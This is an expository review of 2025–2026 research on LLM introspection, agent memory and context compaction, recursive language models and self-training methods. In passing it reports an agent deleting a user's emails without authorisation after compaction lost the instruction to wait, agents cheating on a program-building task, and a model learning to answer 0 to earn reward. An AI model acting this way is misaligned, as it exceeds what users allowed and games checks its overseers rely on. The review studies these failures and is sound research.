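Replications in 2026 suggest that detecting an injected concept and naming it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Among usable responses, Qwen3-235B reported an injection up to 53.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but the control runs were small (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If Qwen had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concept,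 but they were mostly common, concrete words.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Some of the apparent detections were weaker evidence than they seemed. At many layers, an injected Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in *another* model as in itself. Even at a good layer, it sometimes agreed that it felt as though it had hands. But it reported its own injection more often than it agreed to such absurd claims, so there was still an effect to explain.

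*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model had more access to the content of its internal states. The model almost always denied that a concept had been injected into its earlier context. After it read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information, out of a possible 3.2, about which of nine concepts had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection itself makes a model more likely to say the concept, whether or not the model recognises anything. A similar objection applies to the J-space in Claude, because its contents can drive what the model reports.

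Detecting an injected concept and naming it also have different mechanisms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Google's Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain features in the later layers push the model to answer "no". An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress these later features, so the model can answer "yes". The early features differ between concepts but act on a common set of later ones. Naming the concept relies mostly on other parts of the network.

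The same researchers found that this ability comes from the training that follows pretraining. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo, the false alarms disappeared only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. Training also hides some of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect a learned habit of denying internal states.

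The main objection is that these models may only be detecting that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, each trial is either normal or injected, so a model that detects anything unusual scores as well as one that recognises an injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had passed the original test, but they often reported an injection in this condition too. When the options were a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations or no manipulation, the models couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

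Singh and colleagues hold that introspection requires more than a correct report. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold could be right every time without monitoring itself in any richer sense. But they acknowledge that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from. A person can notice that they feel strange without knowing whether the cause is a drug or bad news. The results therefore don't rule out introspection, but they make a correct detection in Lindsey's test weaker evidence of it.

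An injection can also leave a trace that is very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. Early in pretraining, a simple classifier that read the model's activations found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. By the end, the classifier scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The classifier beat chance even on a network with random weights, so pretraining evidently taught the model to use information the architecture already carried. The model's score fell to 37.7% when they injected at a slightly later layer, so even this simple skill is fragile.

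Choosing the most disturbed of nine sentences requires only a comparison, while deciding whether anything happened at all also requires a standard for what is normal. This difference may explain why a base model could do the first task when base models failed Lindsey's test. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asks a model both whether there was an intervention and where. It identifies one component that influences whether the model reports an intervention and another that influences which position it names. This gives some support to the idea that the two answers depend on different processes.

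### Trained readers of activations

Researchers can also train a language model to read activations. In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the reader receives a target model's activations and a question in ordinary language, then answers the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the training examples come from prompts that give the target model a known attribute, such as a persona, so the researchers know the right answer to each question.

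Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this method to a wider range of training tasks. Their reader also answers yes-or-no questions about a text and predicts the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector v. At each placeholder, the software adds v to the reader's own state h, after rescaling it to the same length:

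h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

They tested the reader on models that had learned to keep secrets. One model gave hints about a word it had learned never to say. The reader found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The word appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the reader couldn't have found it just by reconstructing the text. On other questions, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a reader may work out the surrounding text and answer from that, which makes its accuracy hard to interpret.

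Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation h into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average one, the score is

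1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is the average over many activations. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score highly and still contain false statements. When the target model read about Korean historical records, the description mentioned a chronicle that the text never named. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details. But the descriptions do capture some of what the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse instead. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

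| Reader | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Activations and a question | An answer | Against known facts about the prompt |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations, their layer number and a question | An answer | By whether it recovers facts hidden in a model's weights |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A description | By how well a second model rebuilds the activation |

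These tools help people inspect a model, but they don't form a self-reading loop. The reader is a separate model, even if it begins as a copy, and the target never sees the description. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) comes closer by fine-tuning a model to state the activations of its own neurons. The model could instead learn to estimate them from correlated information, but Rubin and colleagues note that changing the activations during training reduced this tendency.

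### Prompts for sustained self-reference

Some researchers have tried to produce a self-reading loop by asking models for one. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focus and continuously feed their output back into their input. They then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models claimed an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. With control prompts, such as one about writing a history of Rome, six of the models almost never did. Claude 4 Opus was the exception and claimed experience in every trial even when the question came with no earlier prompt.

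In a further experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, Berg and colleagues suppressed features associated with deception and role-play. The model then affirmed that it was conscious in 96% of trials, compared with 16% when they amplified the same features. They argue that one would expect the opposite if the claims were role-play. Suppressing the features also made answers more truthful on a standard test than amplifying them did. But that difference came from changing the activations, so it doesn't show that the self-referential prompt improved anything.

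The study came closest to testing ability with 50 paradoxical tasks, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while confirming that it is false. Models that first received the self-referential prompt scored higher, but the scores measured how self-aware the responses sounded, and the study did not check whether the models reasoned better. Every task also ended by inviting the model to reflect on any inner conflict.

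The prompt doesn't give a model any new access to its activations. As Berg and colleagues acknowledge, each token still comes from an ordinary forward pass, and only text returns to the input. Introspective language is also easy to produce in other ways. In *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), researchers told a small Llama model that it was only matching statistical patterns, and its response contained six introspective expressions. Adding a single direction to its activations raised the count to 952. Such language doesn't measure what a model can do, whatever it may show about experience.

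### Whether a readout improves other work

A direct test would give a model a readout of its own states while it works on an unrelated problem, and compare its results with and without the readout. None of these experiments did that. Auditing agents did investigate better when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them natural language autoencoders, but the agents were studying a different model.

Binder and colleagues came closest to testing whether learning to predict its own behaviour gives a model broader abilities. After training models to do this, they tested them on tasks about a model's knowledge of itself and its situation. The models improved on one task that resembled their training but not consistently on the rest, and they showed no clear improvement at coordinating with copies of themselves. This counts against the idea, but the training was narrow, and the models had no readout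 of their internal states to consult while they worked.

A readout might still help when a model's activations contain information that the model can't use. Early in OLMo's training, its activations indicated almost perfectly which sentence had changed, but the model could only guess. A written readout would have put the answer in its context. An experimenter could test this on ordinary problems by giving a model a description of its own activations, a description of its activations from a different problem, or no description. If only the matching description helped, and it helped more than an equal amount of the model's own written reasoning, the benefit would have to come from access to its internal state.

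Until someone runs such a test, the argument that models could reach general intelligence by reading their own activations remains theoretical. Lindsey's results also suggest that today's abilities don't depend much on such self-reading, since Claude Opus 4.1 could program and write well despite missing about four out of five injected concepts. This evidence isn't decisive, because concepts aren't injected in normal use, and a model may track its ordinary states better.

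## Agents that keep notes and reread them

Rereading saved text is a much cruder kind of self-reading than inspecting activations, but models already depend on it for long tasks. A coding agent, for example, is a language model that software runs repeatedly and connects to files and other tools. It may work on one program for hours. Its weights don't change during that time, and its context window fills up, so anything it needs later has to be in text it can reread.

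### How an agent works past its context window

Details vary, but most agents follow much the same cycle:

1. The model works on the task, and everything it reads and writes piles up in its context window. It may also save notes, plans or finished work in files.
2. When the window is nearly full, usually at 90% to 95% of its limit, the software asks the model to summarise the work so far.
3. The software drops the old text and starts a fresh context with the summary and an instruction to continue. Engineers call this compaction.
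4. As the model continues, it opens its files again, or the software searches a store of notes and adds the best matches to the window.
5. When the window fills again, the model writes a new summary from the previous one and the work since.

If s(k) is the kth summary and w(k) is the work that follows it, then

s(k+1) = C(s(k), w(k))

where C is the summariser. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, information that a summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in that session, unless a file or the user supplies it again. A 2,000-token summary has room for only a hundredth as much information as the 200,000 tokens it might replace.

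An early experiment ran this loop with a single prompt. A comment on the forum post *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it*, from about 2023, describes a prompt that had the model reprint the whole prompt, adding only its answers to the questions in it. The prompt had a step counter and spaces for a plan, an action, an observation and long-term memory. The model's task was to find better self-replicating prompts that could become generally intelligent. According to the prompt's author, it worked as a primitive agent but achieved no big self-improvement.

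The comment is only an anecdote, with no named model and no measurements. But the same frozen model wrote every version, and nothing outside the loop checked whether a new version was better than the last. Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues found in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* that when models exchange text only with themselves or each other, prompts tend to evolve that make the receiving model reproduce them. Such prompts can spread without being good at anything else.

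### What a summary loses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The software compacted the context into a summary at 100,000 tokens and then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. It deleted emails after compaction in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the user's instruction to wait.

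In one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. It could no longer compare this description with the user's request. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an error in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone. The next summary would start from the same wrong description, so the error could persist for the rest of the task. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions, perhaps because the summaries still presented deletion as the goal.

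Across a wider set of tests, the summarisers kept 17% of such rules on average, while a separate program that extracted the rules and attached them to the summary kept over 90%. Much of the loss therefore comes from what the summariser leaves out, and a better design can prevent it.

Notes that last beyond one session can go wrong in other ways. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark in an unrelated chat, and five assistants wrote notes about the user. The notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 5% without the remark. With these notes, most of the assistants omitted important information from a later answer more often than with no memory. But notes from a chat without the remark also had some effect, and the remark clearly increased omissions for only one model, DeepSeek.

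A note can also be correct when the agent writes it but become outdated later. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) tested A-MEM, a system of linked notes that has no way to retire old facts. A-MEM found relevant notes more often than any other system tested, with a success rate of 87.6%. It also returned the most outdated facts, and the model that used its notes invented information most often.

### How agents perform as tasks get longer

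Despite these losses, compaction often does little harm to scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long jobs, such as replicating a research paper or rebuilding a program, and varied the number of tokens at which the software compacted their context. At the lowest threshold, 160,000 tokens, the software compacted the GPT models' context 15 to 28 times per run. At 380,000, it compacted most models' context only once or twice. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well at every threshold. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on paper replication at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

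Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the kind of task. The goal never changes, and the agent's progress is saved in its files, so it can recover most of what a summary omits by looking at its own work. The files don't preserve rules about how to work, so the agent can't recover those the same way. The program-building task had three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. These omissions don't explain the cheating they observed, which began before the first summary.

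Saving the entire history to a file didn't help either. On paper replication, the two models with the largest context windows scored about the same with the file as without it, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Evidently, a model can have a complete record and still not use it well.

*HyMem* (2026) reports that removing an agent's memory entirely lowered its success rate by 9.0 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires combining evidence from several documents, and by 18.6 points on GAIA, a test for general assistants. In *HiMem* (2026), removing detailed records of past conversations hurt performance more than removing condensed notes, especially on multi-hop questions, perhaps because a condensed note may omit a fact that links two others.

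Agents also do better when they see fewer notes. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a second model that keeps notes and chooses which ones to show the agent. Showing the agent every note was better than giving it no help, but the average score was 2.8 points lower than when the agent saw only the notes the second model chose. Advice from a helper with no stored notes made the agent worse at airline tasks.

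Few studies follow the effect of memory over time. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) compared four ways of supplying memories as earlier preferences and rules dropped out of the context window. Foresight had the highest success rate at every stage of the task. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), small game-playing agents ran for 4,000 steps. Memory helped them throughout a game about opening doors. But in one maze, a variant that carried its memory from one attempt to the next declined steadily until it did worse than an agent with no memory. Wiping its memory at each attempt removed the decline. These agents are much simpler than a language model with written notes, but the result shows that memory carried forward can eventually make an agent perform worse.

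### Recursive Language Models

Summaries work badly when the answer depends on nearly every line of a long input. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoid the problem by keeping the input outside the model's window. A Recursive Language Model, or RLM, combines an ordinary model with a programming session:

1. The software stores the whole input as a variable (a named piece of data) in Python. The model sees only basic information about it, such as its length and its first few words.
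2. The model writes code to inspect parts of the input, for example by searching for a word. The software runs the code and shows the model only the start of any long result.
3. The code can also call a language model on any part of the input, or on every part in turn, and save the answers in new variables.
4. The model looks at the results, writes more code and continues until it has a final answer.

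With one level of recursion, the calls go to an ordinary model, but with more levels, each call can open its own programming session. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already described programming sessions that start further sessions for subtasks.

One test, OOLONG-Pairs, gives the model a long list of questions and the users who asked them. A typical task is to list every pair of users who both asked about an abbreviation or an abstract concept. In one run, Qwen3-Coder had a language model label the questions in batches of 100, then used ordinary code to group them by user and generate the pairs. No single call to the language model had to process all the users together. One weakness in the run was that Qwen3-Coder kept rechecking an answer it had already stored in a variable, and finally returned something else.

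Zhang and colleagues compared RLMs with other methods on four tests. For GPT-5, the scores out of 100 were as follows.

| Test | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Repeated summaries | RLM without model calls | RLM, one level | RLM, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA: questions about a program's files | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus: evidence among 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
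| OOLONG: labelling and counting nearly every line | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: comparing nearly every pair | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit in its 272,000-token window. The summary method was at a disadvantage because GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, wrote the summaries. Keeping the input outside the window accounts for most of the gain when the task is to find a few facts. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus when it could read the documents from a file. But it scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, where recursive calls made a large difference.

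The RLM with one level of calls cost an average of $0.99 per question on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with $0.57 for repeated summaries. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having the cheaper GPT-5-mini read all the documents would cost $1.50 to $2.75. On OOLONG, the RLM cost $0.43, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. Costs varied a lot because some runs made many unnecessary calls.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small reproduction with 20 questions per condition, reported less favourable results. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% as an RLM with one level of recursion and 55.0% with two. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from zero to 42.1% with one level, but it had scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. On a simple search, DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 with one level and 344.5 with two. The method evidently adds overhead that a model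 may not need if it can already handle the input.

In theory, deep recursion can solve more problems than summarisation. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove that no method confined to a single context can solve more problems than summarisation. If a window of size S is at least as long as the input, deep recursion can solve any problem that takes up to 2^O(S) steps, because the software stores unfinished work outside the window. One level of recursion only matches the best single-context method. The theorem shows only what a suitable model could do, and the required depth can grow exponentially.

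Training also helps. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a model as an RLM on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Its scores on the long tasks rose as its training scores did, while the same model without the programming session improved less. They attribute this to each call still receiving a short, familiar piece of text. They also trained RLM-27B, which improved on the original model by an average of 26.9% across eight difficult tests and used about half as many tokens.

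### A unified context or stored pieces

A recursive language model (RLM) can work through ten million tokens, but it can combine them only as well as it divides the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that running GPT-5.2 as an RLM raised its overall score on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered its maths score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the maths score to 32.0%. To divide a problem well, a model has to identify how the parts depend on one another, which already requires some context integration.

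Searching notes raises the same difficulty. Suppose an agent does the pharmacist's job and has a note about the customer's kidney complaint. When the prescription arrives, the agent might search for notes about the drug and find nothing. It would have to connect the drug with the kidneys before it could find the note that makes the connection important. *RaMem* (2026) also warns that a retrieved fragment may be missing the circumstances in which it was true. The kidney complaint, for example, might have been an infection that has since cleared up.

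*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) calls this kind of remembering "theatrical memory", because the software puts old facts back into the context without changing any lasting state. It compares such systems to people with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder, who can't recall what happened yesterday unless someone tells them. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, similarly contrast a lesson written in a diary, which helps only when the person reads it, with one the person has absorbed.

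Xu and colleagues also calculate when stored examples are a poor substitute for learning a rule. Suppose that there are N possible pairs of concepts and that an agent has notes on n of them. If it is always right about those and has accuracy a on the rest, then reaching a target accuracy t requires

n ≥ N (t − a) / (1 − a)

A set of 100 drugs has 4,950 pairs. An agent that correctly predicts 60% of the interactions it has no notes on would need notes on about 3,700 pairs to reach 90% accuracy overall. A system that learned the underlying rule could need far fewer examples. But if the agent's model can work out the rule from the notes it retrieves, its accuracy on pairs without notes may already exceed 90%, and the disadvantage disappears. Xu and colleagues haven't tested how often leading models can do this.

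Notes give an agent access to stored pieces of information, but the model integrates them only when the right ones are in its context window together. A running summary is closer to a shared state, because every later step can read it and it influences what the agent looks up next. How well either works depends heavily on the model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it, and predicts that models will use their notes better as they become more intelligent. If so, good use of notes results partly from a model's ability to integrate context, even though notes can also help make up for a lack of it.

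## Models trained on their own output

Training a model on text it has written changes the model itself, whereas rereading its notes only gives it information. The training could therefore, in principle, give the model a skill it lacked. A reader suggested something like this in a comment on *Autonomy the Missing AGI Ingredient*, a forum post from about 2022. A model that kept training on its own conversations might add them to its long-term memory and might learn that conversations involving itself are special. With enough examples of written-out work, it could also learn to record intermediate results and build on them.

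Reasoning models have since confirmed the second idea. The first is difficult because conversations contain the model's mistakes, and training on everything would teach it those too. The methods that work best train only on output that passes a check.

### Sample, check and train

An early version of the recipe comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers, and it repeats four steps:

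1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. The software keeps the attempts whose final answer is right.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the software supplies the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. It stores the successful attempts without the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the software kept, then use the improved model for the next round.

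The experiments used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. With worked examples alone, it got less than 1% of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on numbers of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on 10,000 sums without written reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. But the method checks only the final answer. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a random guess passes one time in five, and some bad reasoning gets into the training data.

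The recipe works because a model often succeeds occasionally at things it can't do reliably. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that ten independent attempts include a right answer is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, ten independent attempts will include a correct answer 89% of the time. A verifier can pick out the correct answers, and training on them raises the model's chance of success. But if the chance per attempt is 0.1%, ten attempts will include a correct answer only 1% of the time, and if it is zero, more attempts won't help. Zelikman and colleagues added hints because training otherwise stalled once the model stopped solving new problems.

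With reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the standard way of training reasoning models, a model also learns from its failures. In a common version, the software scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the average score for that question. If two of ten attempts are right, those two get +0.8 and the others get −0.2, and training makes the model more likely to write attempts like the right ones and less likely to write attempts like the wrong ones. If all ten fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

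Good verifiers exist where checking is much easier than solving. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a proof that takes a mathematician years to find but that the proof checker Lean can verify in seconds. They argue that such checks stay reliable as models improve. This is true of proofs but less true of software, because a program can pass its tests without working correctly.

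### Training without a verifier

Most questions have no answer key. One substitute is majority voting, in which the software treats the model's most common answer as the right one. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts at a question give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong answer. With enough attempts the wrong answer wins the vote, and training strengthens it. He and colleagues show that if p is the majority answer's share of attempts, a full round of training changes it to

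p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how closely training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β = 1, the wrong answer rises from 30% to 54%, 76% and then 90% in three rounds, while the right answer falls from 20% to 3%. In practice each round goes only part of the way, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, its share approaches 100%. If the right answer had been the most common, the same process would have made the model reliable.

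When He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model in this way, it at first matched or beat a version trained on the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they could find, performance collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which another small Qwen model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It had learned to answer 0 regardless of the problem, so all its attempts agreed and earned full reward.

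*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) attributes such collapses mainly to wrong labels, because training stayed stable when those labels were removed. But removing the wrong labels requires knowing the true answers.

Majority voting nevertheless works better than this account suggests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a maths test from 66.4 to 85.2, based on the model's majority answers before and after training. If training could only strengthen each question's most common answer, that score would hardly have moved. Wilson and colleagues attribute the gain to the weights that all questions share. In a typical batch, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest comes from other questions.

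Wrong labels therefore do little harm if their errors are unrelated. The combined effect of B unrelated errors grows only with √B, while the effect of B labels that push in a shared direction grows with B. For 256 questions, those factors are 16 and 256. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of them. Flipping up to 30% of the true labels at random left the direction of training intact, but flipping the same share by a rule that in effect favoured short answers destroyed it.

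In this kind of training, the weights act as a shared state, since what the model learns from one question changes how it answers another. He et al. observed this on a small scale. When they rewarded a model for its confidence on single problems that it mostly got wrong, it began to solve two other problems it had previously failed.

The errors eventually stop cancelling out. Wilson and colleagues found that training on the true answers still gave better results in the end, and they expect majority voting to fail when a model makes the same systematic error across many questions. A model that answers 0 to everything makes this kind of error. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that collapse gets worse as the number of training problems grows, so adding more problems can't replace checking the answers.

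When two answers start out nearly level, chance in the first few votes can also decide which one takes over, according to *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026). In one simulation, the answer that started slightly behind won 30% of the time. In the paper's longer training runs, one answer reached a probability of 95% on 1,792 questions, and no other answer ever overtook it on any of them.

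### What a closed loop can add

A model that trains on its own text, with no outside input, can't learn a new fact about the world, such as whether a particular customer has kidney disease, because what it writes depends only on its weights, its prompts and the random numbers used in sampling. But it can do more computation on the information it already has and store the result. For example, a model whose weights encode that the kidneys clear a certain drug could work out what this means for patients with kidney disease, train on the conclusion, and later recall it in one step.

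A verifier adds a little information from outside the model. Each right-or-wrong verdict supplies at most one bit, but over millions of attempts this can add up to a great deal. What the model can learn also depends on what the verifier can check. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its axioms, but only an observation or an experiment can establish that a drug works.

Repeated training without fresh information can also lose what the first model knew. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained in succession on one another's output suffer model collapse. As *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the finding, the rare parts of the original data disappear and later models drift towards a degenerate version of it. For example, if a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents a model writes, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out.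 If the next model trains only on a sample that omits the fact, no later model can recover it.

The main reply is that developers can keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when generated text was added to real text instead of replacing it. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be milder in realistic training. STaR has its own safeguards, because each round starts again from the original model and the answer key never changes. Model collapse is therefore a weak argument against training on generated text in general, though it is a good one against training in a loop with no outside data or checks.

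### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Even with a verifier, a model learns only from solutions it has managed to write. Researchers therefore dispute whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with the base models they came from. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The base models could also already produce the trained models' solutions. The study concludes that the base model sets the limit, and that learning from a stronger model's output (distillation) can extend it.

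Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, take the opposite view. Suppose that a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the problem is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

If training raises a model's accuracy on each of five steps to 70%, its chance of getting all five right becomes 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, so it now succeeds in about one of every six attempts at a problem that had seemed impossible. Wang and colleagues tested this by training models only on single operations in four artificial systems, one of them based on the Rubik's Cube, then testing them on chains of two to five operations. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole chain fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made some skills worse, because it improved the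 average reward at their expense.

The two sides partly disagree about whether a model that very rarely succeeds at a task has a latent ability or lacks the ability. Wang and colleagues say that a model lacks an ability if it fails every one of a large number of attempts, such as 128. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 would fail all 128 about 73% of the time, but it would probably succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

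The distinction matters less as problems get longer. If a problem has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would need about 170,000 attempts per success, too many for the ability to be useful in practice. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time would need about 35. Because the improved model solves some ten-step problems, it can also learn from them, and training can advance to problems that were out of reach at the start. This is the best argument that a model can build an ability from its own output, although it still needs some initial success at each step and a way to check the results.

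An experiment from October 2026 suggests that the necessary changes can be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 competition maths problems. The base model wrote the solution, but at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models preferred different next tokens, the software used the trained model's choice. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which was 90.5% of the gain from training. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain.

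When each system had 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training evidently suppressed some useful variety. These results support the view that most of the knowledge was already in the base model. But the borrowed tokens also lengthened the base model's solutions from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200. Knowing when to stop and check a result may take only a few tokens, but it is part of the cognitive control that *What LLMs lack* found missing.

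### Models that write their own training data

In these methods, the model supplies the attempts and people decide how to train on them. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave the model some of that decision as well. Their system, SEAL, has a model write a "self-edit", which consists of training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. It works as two nested loops:

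1. The model reads a new passage and writes several self-edits, such as lists of the passage's implications.
2. In the inner loop, the software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit and asks the copy questions about the passage, which it can no longer see.
3. In the outer loop, the software trains the original model to write more self-edits like the one whose copy scored best.

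The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a reading test. They also had it learn 200 passages in a single training run.

| Training data | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
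| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, but restating its content in a form the model could learn from did help. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuned models can answer reversed questions if their training data states the reversals. SEAL's advantage over implications written by GPT-4.1 was negligible when the model trained on a single passage but clearer when it trained on 200. The questions covered only the passages, so they didn't test whether the model could connect its new knowledge with what it already knew.

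Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on ARC puzzles, using a model with 1 billion parameters. Each self-edit specified how to vary the example grids and how to train on them. On eight test puzzles, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to the right answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% without fine-tuning. But the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with suitable training, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people.

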